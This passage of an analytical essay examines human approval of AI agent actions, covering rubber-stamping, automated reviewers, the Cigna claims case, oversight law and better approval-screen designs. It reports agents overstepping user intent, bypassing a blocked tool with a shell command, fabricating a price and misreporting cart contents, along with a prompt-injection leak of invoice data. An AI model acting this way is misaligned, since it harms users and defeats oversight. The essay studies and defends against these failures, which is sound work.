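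Commercial coding agents already offer automated review. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model allowed eight actions, all necessary for the tasks, and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants then approved 46.1% of the overreach requests, so every overreach action that ran in that group had a person's approval.

The test covered only 18 prepared actions, and the model made a single decision on each, so the result does not show how reliable such reviewers are. But it suggests that an AI reviewer could sometimes catch more overreach than the owner would. Under the argument from safety, that might be enough reason to accept the reviewer's approval.

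Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, distinguishes who carries out a decision from who may change how the system makes it. An AI reviewer that checks whether a file is an exact duplicate is carrying out the owner's rule. The owner consented when she wrote that rule, so the reviewer doesn't need to add new consent and only confirms that hers covers this file.

If the owner has left a question open, such as whether a slightly blurred copy of a photograph is worth keeping, the reviewer cannot treat a good prediction of her taste as her answer. She could explicitly let it decide, for instance by allowing it to discard blurred copies as it sees fit until the end of the month. She would then be consenting to the reviewer's discretion, and that consent would have to meet the same conditions as any other standing rule.

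Lukyanenko does not say that an owner's designated proxy has to be human. If an AI could serve as proxy without limits, the owner could appoint it once and never be consulted again. The AI would then approve every decision, and the owner would have given blanket consent.

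## When approval becomes a rubber stamp

An owner can end up giving blanket consent without appointing a proxy, by clicking "allow" on every request. Each click is then a rubber stamp, because she would have approved the request even if it had been wrong.

A correct approval can still be a rubber stamp, because the definition depends on what the person would have done with a different list. Suppose the woman with the Holidays folder approves the deletion of 212 files and loses nothing, because all of them are duplicates. Her approval was still a rubber stamp if she would have clicked just as readily on a list that included 60 photographs she has nowhere else, because it would not have protected them.

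An approval can catch some kinds of mistakes and be a rubber stamp for others. The office manager who approved the edited "tidy_archive" script would probably have refused a command to erase the payroll folder. Even someone who studies every request closely will approve a wrong one if it leaves out the facts that would reveal the mistake, or if she has no power to refuse.

A log of clicks doesn't show which approvals were rubber stamps. To find out, a researcher has to include some requests that the reviewer should refuse and measure the share of them that she approves, called the unsafe approval rate.

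### What a high approval rate shows

Rare refusals are weaker evidence that approval doesn't work than they seem, though people who doubt it often cite them. Suppose 1 request in 200 is bad, and a careful reviewer refuses 80% of the bad requests and, by mistake, 1% of the good ones. Out of 20,000 requests, she refuses 80 of the 100 bad ones and 199 of the 19,900 good ones, and approves the remaining 19,721, or 98.6%. A colleague who refuses 279 requests at random without reading any has the same approval rate, but he approves about 99 bad requests instead of 20.

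If a share *p* of requests is bad, and the reviewer refuses a share *h* of the bad ones and a share *f* of the good ones, she approves a share 1 − *ph* − (1 − *p*)*f* of all requests. When *p* is very small, *h* hardly affects this total, so the approval rate mostly measures how often she refuses good requests.

For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many users are clicking by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of requests if fewer than 3% were bad.

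Plan approvals in Claude Code offer a more informative comparison within the same product. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are clearly willing to say no. But they often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan more often than they spot a dangerous command.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. These users have in effect approved in advance whatever the agent does next.

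Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 86.4% approved it.

That figure may be too high for people who supervise their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and some may have assumed nothing bad could happen. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make an alternative to manual approval the default. But the swapped commands were clearly dangerous, and a subtler mistake would presumably have got past even more people.

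### Why people stop checking

One cause of rubber-stamping is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps returning without consequence. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop could be a selection effect, since testers who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. Habituation can also begin much sooner. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at computer warnings and found a large drop in visual processing by the second time a warning appeared.

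People also miss things because those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Because of this low-prevalence effect, a reviewer gets worse at catching an agent's bad requests as the agent improves and makes fewer of them.

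The owner still gains overall. If those miss rates applied to an agent whose bad requests fell from 10% to 1%, the number getting through would fall from 160 in 10,000 requests to 30, about a fivefold improvement from a tenfold drop in bad requests. The miss rates may not carry over, because reading a request is different from scanning a picture. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) also found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer. Many of the misses were probably hasty keypresses by people who noticed the target a moment too late, so a short delay before a deletion takes effect might prevent some of the harm.

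A third cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 46% when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists could at least see the mammograms, whereas an owner often has only the agent's description of her files.

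Even a reviewer who is neither bored nor credulous may not have enough time to review each request properly. Reviewing 200 bare requests takes about 54 minutes at the median pace in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, or about 16 seconds per request. An owner who has only 20 minutes can give each one six seconds.

Extra time to review a prompt is of limited help when the prompt leaves out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". As with "tidy_archive", the command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, and studying the prompt for longer won't reveal that code.

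Finally, a reviewer may recognise a bad request but have no real power to refuse it. Some coding agents run commands in a sandbox and, when a command fails there, offer to run it again outside. The user can refuse, but then the work stops. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. A refusal can also fail to stop the act. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that could not read a file with one tool, so they read it with a shell command. A software policy had usually blocked these agents, but a practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had a similar worry about his own refusals.

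The six causes call for different remedies. Sending owners fewer requests would reduce habituation and time pressure, but would not help if the requests are uninformative. Better information would not help an owner who is unable to refuse.

### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files on people's computers. Users filed 205 of them as issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. The others came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a public database of security flaws. The collection covers 13 products and excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive act.

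The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often by enabling what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request was uninformative, and some reports had both problems. User review was a less common cause than the AI model itself (168 reports) or the software around it (218), and many reports had more than one cause.

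In one report, delete protection made cleaning up duplicate files with the coding agent Cursor tedious, so the user turned it off. With nothing left to stop it, Cursor later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues describe users who face hundreds of prompts in a session and accept the risk of having none. They propose a filesystem, YoloFS, that asks for fewer and better-informed approvals.

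These numbers don't measure how often agents destroy data or how often approval fails. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm, or how many bad requests users refused, because people rarely post about a deletion they prevented. The reports are also skewed towards harm that someone noticed. In 83% of the reports where the user's awareness was known, most users had noticed at once, which suggests that less obvious losses and leaks are missing from the collection. A product can also top the list because more people use it.

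The reports show that these failures happen and how they happen, but not how much risk skipping approval adds. Automatic approval appears in about 28% of the reports, and Anthropic says that 25% of its interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. The similarity of these figures doesn't establish that skipping approval adds almost no risk, because the reports cover 13 products and Anthropic's figure covers only one. Sessions without checks may also involve different work, and users can turn off checks after a session starts.

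### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a second language model review actions in the user's place. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* dates the launch to 24 March 2026. From 14 August, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans.

In auto mode, Claude Code still reads files without review. It also edits files inside the project folder freely, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits in the version history. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs toward blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

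The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A human reviewer usually lacks this protection, because the agent's explanation is often the most readable part of the request.

The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, but that is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. O'Neill's point about descriptions applies to software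 too, since the user had consented to tidying and the reviewer treated that as consent to the agent's method.

Anthropic also gave the reviewer the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 testers. The reviewer blocked 937 of the commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers, who had nothing of their own at stake, would have added very little.

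Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful act that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as damage to a live business system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

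The comparison also uses typical users. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment would equally support giving users better approval requests, but its design could not test that option.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Rubber-stamping is older than AI agents, and institutions can build it into a job. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing did not meet the company's criteria, the claim went to a company doctor, who could deny it along with many others.

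The news organisation ProPublica reported on the system in 2023 from internal documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* recounts that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes the complaint that followed, which alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Even at one minute per claim, this would have taken her 1,000 hours.

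A doctor who spends a minute on a list of 50 claims and denies them together averages 1.2 seconds per claim, but she may not have looked at each one for that long. In that minute she might confirm that the rule was sensible for that kind of test, but she could not find out whether one of the 50 patients had an unusual reason for needing it. So her signature could be a real check if she was supposed to be approving the rule, but a rubber stamp if she was supposed to be judging each claim.

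In their part of the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs suing Cigna argue that the company told members a physician would determine medical necessity but denied claims in batches without evaluating each one. The complaint also alleges that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned. That suggests many errors, but the error rate among all denials could be much lower because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

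Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. It has described PxDx as a simple tool for speeding up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also says nobody is denied care, because the review takes place after treatment. Patients who then receive the bill may disagree, but Cigna's response is relevant to how carefully a doctor needed to review each claim.

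No court has decided who is right. A federal judge in California let part of the case proceed, Courthouse News reported, and dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible. Another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, and two named plaintiffs remained. In a further *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the parties asked the court for more time. They still had to take testimony and argue over whether the two plaintiffs could represent a wider class of patients.

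### What the law counts as human involvement

Several laws try to separate real human involvement from a signature. They cover different decisions and ask different things of the person:

| Rule | Decisions covered | What it requires of the person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions about individuals with legal or similarly significant effects | Enough influence that the decision is not "solely" automated |
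| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Largely the same | "Meaningful human involvement", or else safeguards for the individual |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of high-risk AI, for example in hiring, credit or policing | The ability to understand, override and stop the system |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Administrative decisions by federal departments | The final decision, at the two highest of four impact levels |

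Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. Under European regulators' guidelines, a company can't avoid the prohibition by having an employee click "confirm". If the employee routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

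In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown its staff played more than a symbolic part in dismissing several drivers. Later that year the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case in which Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reported that the company called the fine disproportionate and said people are now involved in such decisions.

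Britain relaxed the rule on 5 February 2026, when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in domestic law. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase the Act leaves the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to explain in more detail.

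The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out draft criteria for human review. A person should review each decision before it takes effect and be able to change it. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed, and designing the system does not count as review. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

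By these criteria, a doctor who denied 50 claims after a minute's glance would probably not be meaningfully involved. But the criteria describe the reviewer's position and conduct, and don't require an organisation to measure how many wrong recommendations the reviewer approves. A trained employee with full authority could meet most of the criteria and still have a high unsafe approval rate.

The ICO's position is not final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

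Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping those people stay aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

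Canada's directive is the only one of the four that explicitly grades decisions by how reversible their effects are. Federal departments may fully automate decisions whose effects are brief or easy to reverse. If the effects are hard to reverse or permanent, a person must make the final decision. A data-management AI could use the same distinction, though the directive binds only the government.

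Most of what such an AI does falls outside all four rules. Removing duplicate holiday photographs is not a decision about a person, and moving old invoices to cheaper storage has no legal effect on anyone. Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a rule a human has already set is not making its own decision, so much of what an AI does under an owner's standing rules would also be exempt. The AI Act's recitals mention detecting duplicates among applications and sorting documents into categories as narrow procedural tasks that need not count as high-risk.

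Some housekeeping can seriously affect people. If an agent evaluates former employees' records and deletes the ones it considers unimportant, one of those employees may lose the only proof of her pension rights. The firm might then have to show that the head of personnel was meaningfully involved in the decision, and a click on "approve all" would be poor evidence of that.

A regulator can also oversee an AI's routine data maintenance through the ordinary duty to keep personal data secure. On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents. According to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data, and cites human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging approach. This is much narrower than requiring consent to every decision. The ICO accepts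 that approval steps add friction but suggests they may be necessary.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He cites empirical evidence that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and do not consistently improve when they get an explanation. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because a government can say that a human makes the final decision. If an algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved its output.

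Green therefore thinks that requiring human oversight may be worse than not requiring it, because without the requirement the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it before the agency adopts it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers evidence against the first step. It describes workers who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. The workers did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. The wrong scores looked odd next to other information they had, such as the caller's account. The study covers one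 workplace, and the workers did not catch every error, but it shows that people can sometimes pass the counterfactual test and suggests that independent information enables them to do so.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, such as treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and having someone to hold accountable. A benefit claimant may reasonably want to be heard by a person even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. These reasons support some oversight rules, but they give less support to approval requests, where the owner does the clicking and nobody else is asking to be heard. Elish's concept of moral crumple zones also casts doubt on the appeal to accountability, because a person with little control can end up with most of the blame.

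Green writes about the state, and an owner who lets an agent sort her own files has more freedom to accept the risk. The second step of his argument still applies, though. A vendor could give an agent the power to delete all of a customer's data and call the approval prompt the safeguard. Under Green's proposal, the vendor would first have to show how often people using that prompt refuse requests they should refuse. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of such requests.

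## What an approval request should show

Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger from the command itself. Other requests contain nothing suspicious, so even a careful reader might approve them. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a document containing instructions planted by an attacker and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. If the user approves the request, the auditor receives the rows that the user wanted to withhold.

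The invoice case is a cumulative violation, as is the proposal to close the archive account that held a firm's last copies of its contracts. A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only if she knows the earlier steps. She can recognise a local violation from the proposed action alone, for example because the recipient is someone the user has ruled out.

Highlighting the recipient's name would help a reviewer catch a local violation but not a cumulative one. She could instead read a log of everything the agent has done, but she would have to work out which of the earlier steps matter.

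### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that does this work for the reviewer. It follows four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word, so that she does not have to remember it.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of what the agent is about to do and not from the agent's paraphrase.
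- Combine the pending action and the relevant history in one statement of the consequence.
- Link each claim to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

For the invoices, the screen would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It would not label this a violation. The user would compare this information with her own instruction and decide whether to approve.

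To test the design, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different screen. The bare prompt briefly described the action. The exact-action prompt added the tool's inputs. The full log added the original instruction and every earlier event in chronological order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, organised by the four principles. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests about email, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions.

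| | Bare prompt | Exact action | Full log | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension accuracy | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Reported workload (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

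Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when the full log replaced the bare prompt, and by another 8.3 points when a screen organised the same facts by consequence. After statistical adjustment, the second drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the consequence screen may be no safer than the log. It was probably quicker, by about five seconds a decision, which would be a reason to prefer it even if the two were equally safe.

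The consequence screen did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a small diagram of where the file came from.

The bare and exact-action prompts also did not show the user's instruction, so part of the log's advantage may come from telling volunteers what the user had forbidden. A real owner often knows this because she wrote the instruction. The advantage would be more realistic for an owner who wrote it six months ago and may have forgotten it.

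The study has other limits. The volunteers were unpaid, came from social media and had none of their own data at stake. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so suspicion was justified far more often than it would be in an office.

If 100 out of 20,000 requests were bad and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop about 76 of the bad requests with the consequence screen, compared with 45 with the bare prompt. They would also refuse about 2,800 legitimate requests, compared with about 1,700. Reviewers who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse fewer legitimate ones but miss more bad ones. The consequence screen therefore seems best suited to actions such as permanent deletion and disclosure, where stopping one mistake is worth some unnecessary refusals.

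### Keeping the record separate from the agent

The agent's own statement of the consequence can mislead the owner. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant asked an agent to add side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if she receives the wrong evidence, and that she needs an independent basis for her judgement.

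Hossain and colleagues get their evidence from a recorder that captures the tool calls the agent actually makes, with their inputs and effects. The recorder never reads the agent's description of its work. A second program uses these events to track lineage, meaning which files the agent derived from which others, where it copied them and who gained access. If the agent writes a new file *z* after reading the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the program gives *z* the ancestry of all of them:

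L(*z*) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

L is the set of sources in a file's history. Renaming a file does not remove its history, so report.csv stays linked to the invoice rows. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it also counts inputs that the agent read but did not copy.

In the invoice case, knowing that a file came from the raw rows is not enough, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from them. The software has to check how the agent derived the file, for instance whether it added up the rows or only selected them. Before a consequential action, a monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

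Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers on 120 violating actions and 120 harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Without lineage, it caught only 48 of the cumulative violations, and without memory of earlier steps, it caught only 16. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction, it caught 30 of them and false alarms tripled to 15. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the user forbade.

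The monitor can also act as a gate, a control outside the AI model that stops an action. In 120 runs under attack, one small agent carried out unauthorised actions 52 times without the gate and 6 times with it. With the gate, it completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

These results come from five scripted variants of each of 24 attack templates, so they cover less variety than 120 unrelated attacks would. They also depend on a complete record. When the researchers hid some events, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. An owner's record would often be incomplete, because colleagues edit files on their own laptops and outside services keep their own copies. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. That would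 direct the owner's attention to cases where she may have information the software lacks, such as whether a colleague still has a copy.

### The other choices in designing a request

What the screen shows is only one part of an approval request's design. Wang and colleagues compared approval requests in production systems, research prototypes and add-on tools along six dimensions. The right-hand column below shows how each dimension applies to an AI's request to delete data permanently.

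| Dimension | Options in use or proposed | For a permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command, a batch, a plan, a changed file or wider access | The change to the data |
| Granularity | Each command, each kind of tool, each plan, a whole session, or finer as risk rises | One request for each group of files she might treat differently |
| Trigger | Every action, leaving a sandbox, high estimated risk, a listed dangerous command, a user's rule, or low confidence in the agent | A fixed rule, such as "ask before erasing a last copy" |
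| Possible answers | Yes or no, "always allow", edit first, or yes with comments | Yes, no or edit, without "always allow" |
| Reducing fatigue | Remembered answers, sandboxes, risk screening, plan approval, session-wide permission or no checks | Fewer requests about harmless actions |
| Information shown | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a before-and-after comparison, a plan, or a summary with details on demand | A summary with details on demand |

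Even the best approval screen is useless if it never appears, so the choice of trigger matters. Some software lets the agent decide to ask when its confidence is low. This would help when the agent cannot classify a blurred photograph, but not when it confidently mistakes 60 edited photographs for exact copies. A rule that requires approval before deleting the last copy of a file does not depend on the agent's confidence, though it needs an accurate record of the copies.

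Existing products tend to show the least information in their most common approval requests. Wang and colleagues found that the most detailed displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, accompany file edits and plans. Requests to run a command are far more common, but most show only the command.

Wang and colleagues think the most promising way to reduce fatigue is risk screening, in which software approves low-risk actions and asks about the rest. They cite RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in its tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 production systems they examined had adopted it.

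### When a better display makes people overconfident

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, who worked at a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and made up an estimate, which only three participants noticed.

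In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using different summaries. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and a flowchart of the steps appeared to encourage this. Participants judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly with the flowchart and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

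The researchers then built a new screen around the checklist. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the evidence. In the third study, 12 new participants used both this screen and the ordinary one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the old. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new screen and 73% with the old. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen, compared with 3.6 with the old.

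With so few participants, all of these differences are imprecise. The increase in confidence is still a concern for approval requests, because an owner who feels sure is less likely to open the list of files. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised confidence. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick.

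Hossain and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with confidence matching accuracy better on the consequence screen than on the log. Their screen displayed no verdict and took its facts from an independent record, which may explain the difference, though the tasks and participants differed too. Every statement on their screen was also correct. They say a further study should show people wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how many they catch. Until someone does that, nobody knows whether an owner would notice a false "another copy exists" more often than Grunde-McLaughlin's participants noticed a false tick.

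Participants in the second study also valued seeing what the agent had failed to find. One said the other designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". A deletion request should therefore distinguish "no other copy exists" from "the software could not search your sister's laptop".

### Questions that make the reviewer think

If people trust a good display too readily, the software could make them think before they answer. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the agent's, or for a reason tied to the evidence before they accept a risky change. It cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) with 199 participants, in which forcing functions reduced but did not eliminate overreliance on an AI, and explanations did not reduce it. The book also warns that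 experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text.

Evidence on plans is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks that came with an AI's plan and draft, some of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

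People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and significantly less often than people who considered a failed step, but they did not differ reliably from people who had no question. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and participants, the assumptions question was linked to lower odds of accurate feedback than no question. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, but their results do not establish that it is better than asking no question.

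A forcing question may fail because it makes people do something without leading them to the fact that matters. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs while supervising agents, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. For a deletion, software can produce much of the relevant evidence, for example by counting the remaining copies. A question is more useful when only the owner knows the answer, as with "Are any of these clients still active?"

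### One deletion request, line by line

The office manager has approved "Run tidy_archive?" 20 times, and nothing in this Friday's request tells her that the edited script will erase 340 contracts. Suppose, too, that the agent deleted the office computer's copies in April because the archive had them. A better request would have these lines:

| Line | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "Permanently erase 340 contracts from Archive?" | It names the change to the data, and it comes first because many people read no further. |
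| "Your instruction, 6 February: 'Tidy the archive every Friday.'" | She can judge whether erasing contracts is part of what she asked for. |
| "The software found no other copies. The agent deleted the office copies on 14 April." | It connects the deletion with the earlier step that made it dangerous. |
| "You will not be able to restore them." | It tells her that withdrawing her consent later will not help. |
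| "New this week: a colleague changed tidy_archive on Tuesday. Earlier runs erased no contracts." | It warns her that this request differs from the 20 she approved. |
| "Reason given in the script: 'past retention date'. Nobody has verified this." | It presents the reason as a claim. |
| "Not known: whether any of these contracts is still in force." | It shows a gap that she or a lawyer may be able to fill. |
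| "Open the list of contracts. Compare the old and new scripts." | She can check the claims above. |
| "Keep the contracts and tidy the rest. Erase the contracts too. Stop this task. Never erase contracts." | She can refuse part of the job, all of it, or every future act of this kind. |

Ordinary software, not the agent, should write all of these lines. It can count the contracts by running the script on a copy of the folder, and take the line about April from the lineage record. It should also search for other copies just before it shows the request, because someone may have restored the contracts since April. If the script changes again after she answers, her approval should no longer count.

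The opening line and the quoted instruction reflect how people already judge requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a quarter of practitioners said they focused on a request's command or title, and 67.3% were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task. One interviewee asks an agent why it proposes to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it himself. The choices on the last line help with another complaint. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval, not just accept or reject.

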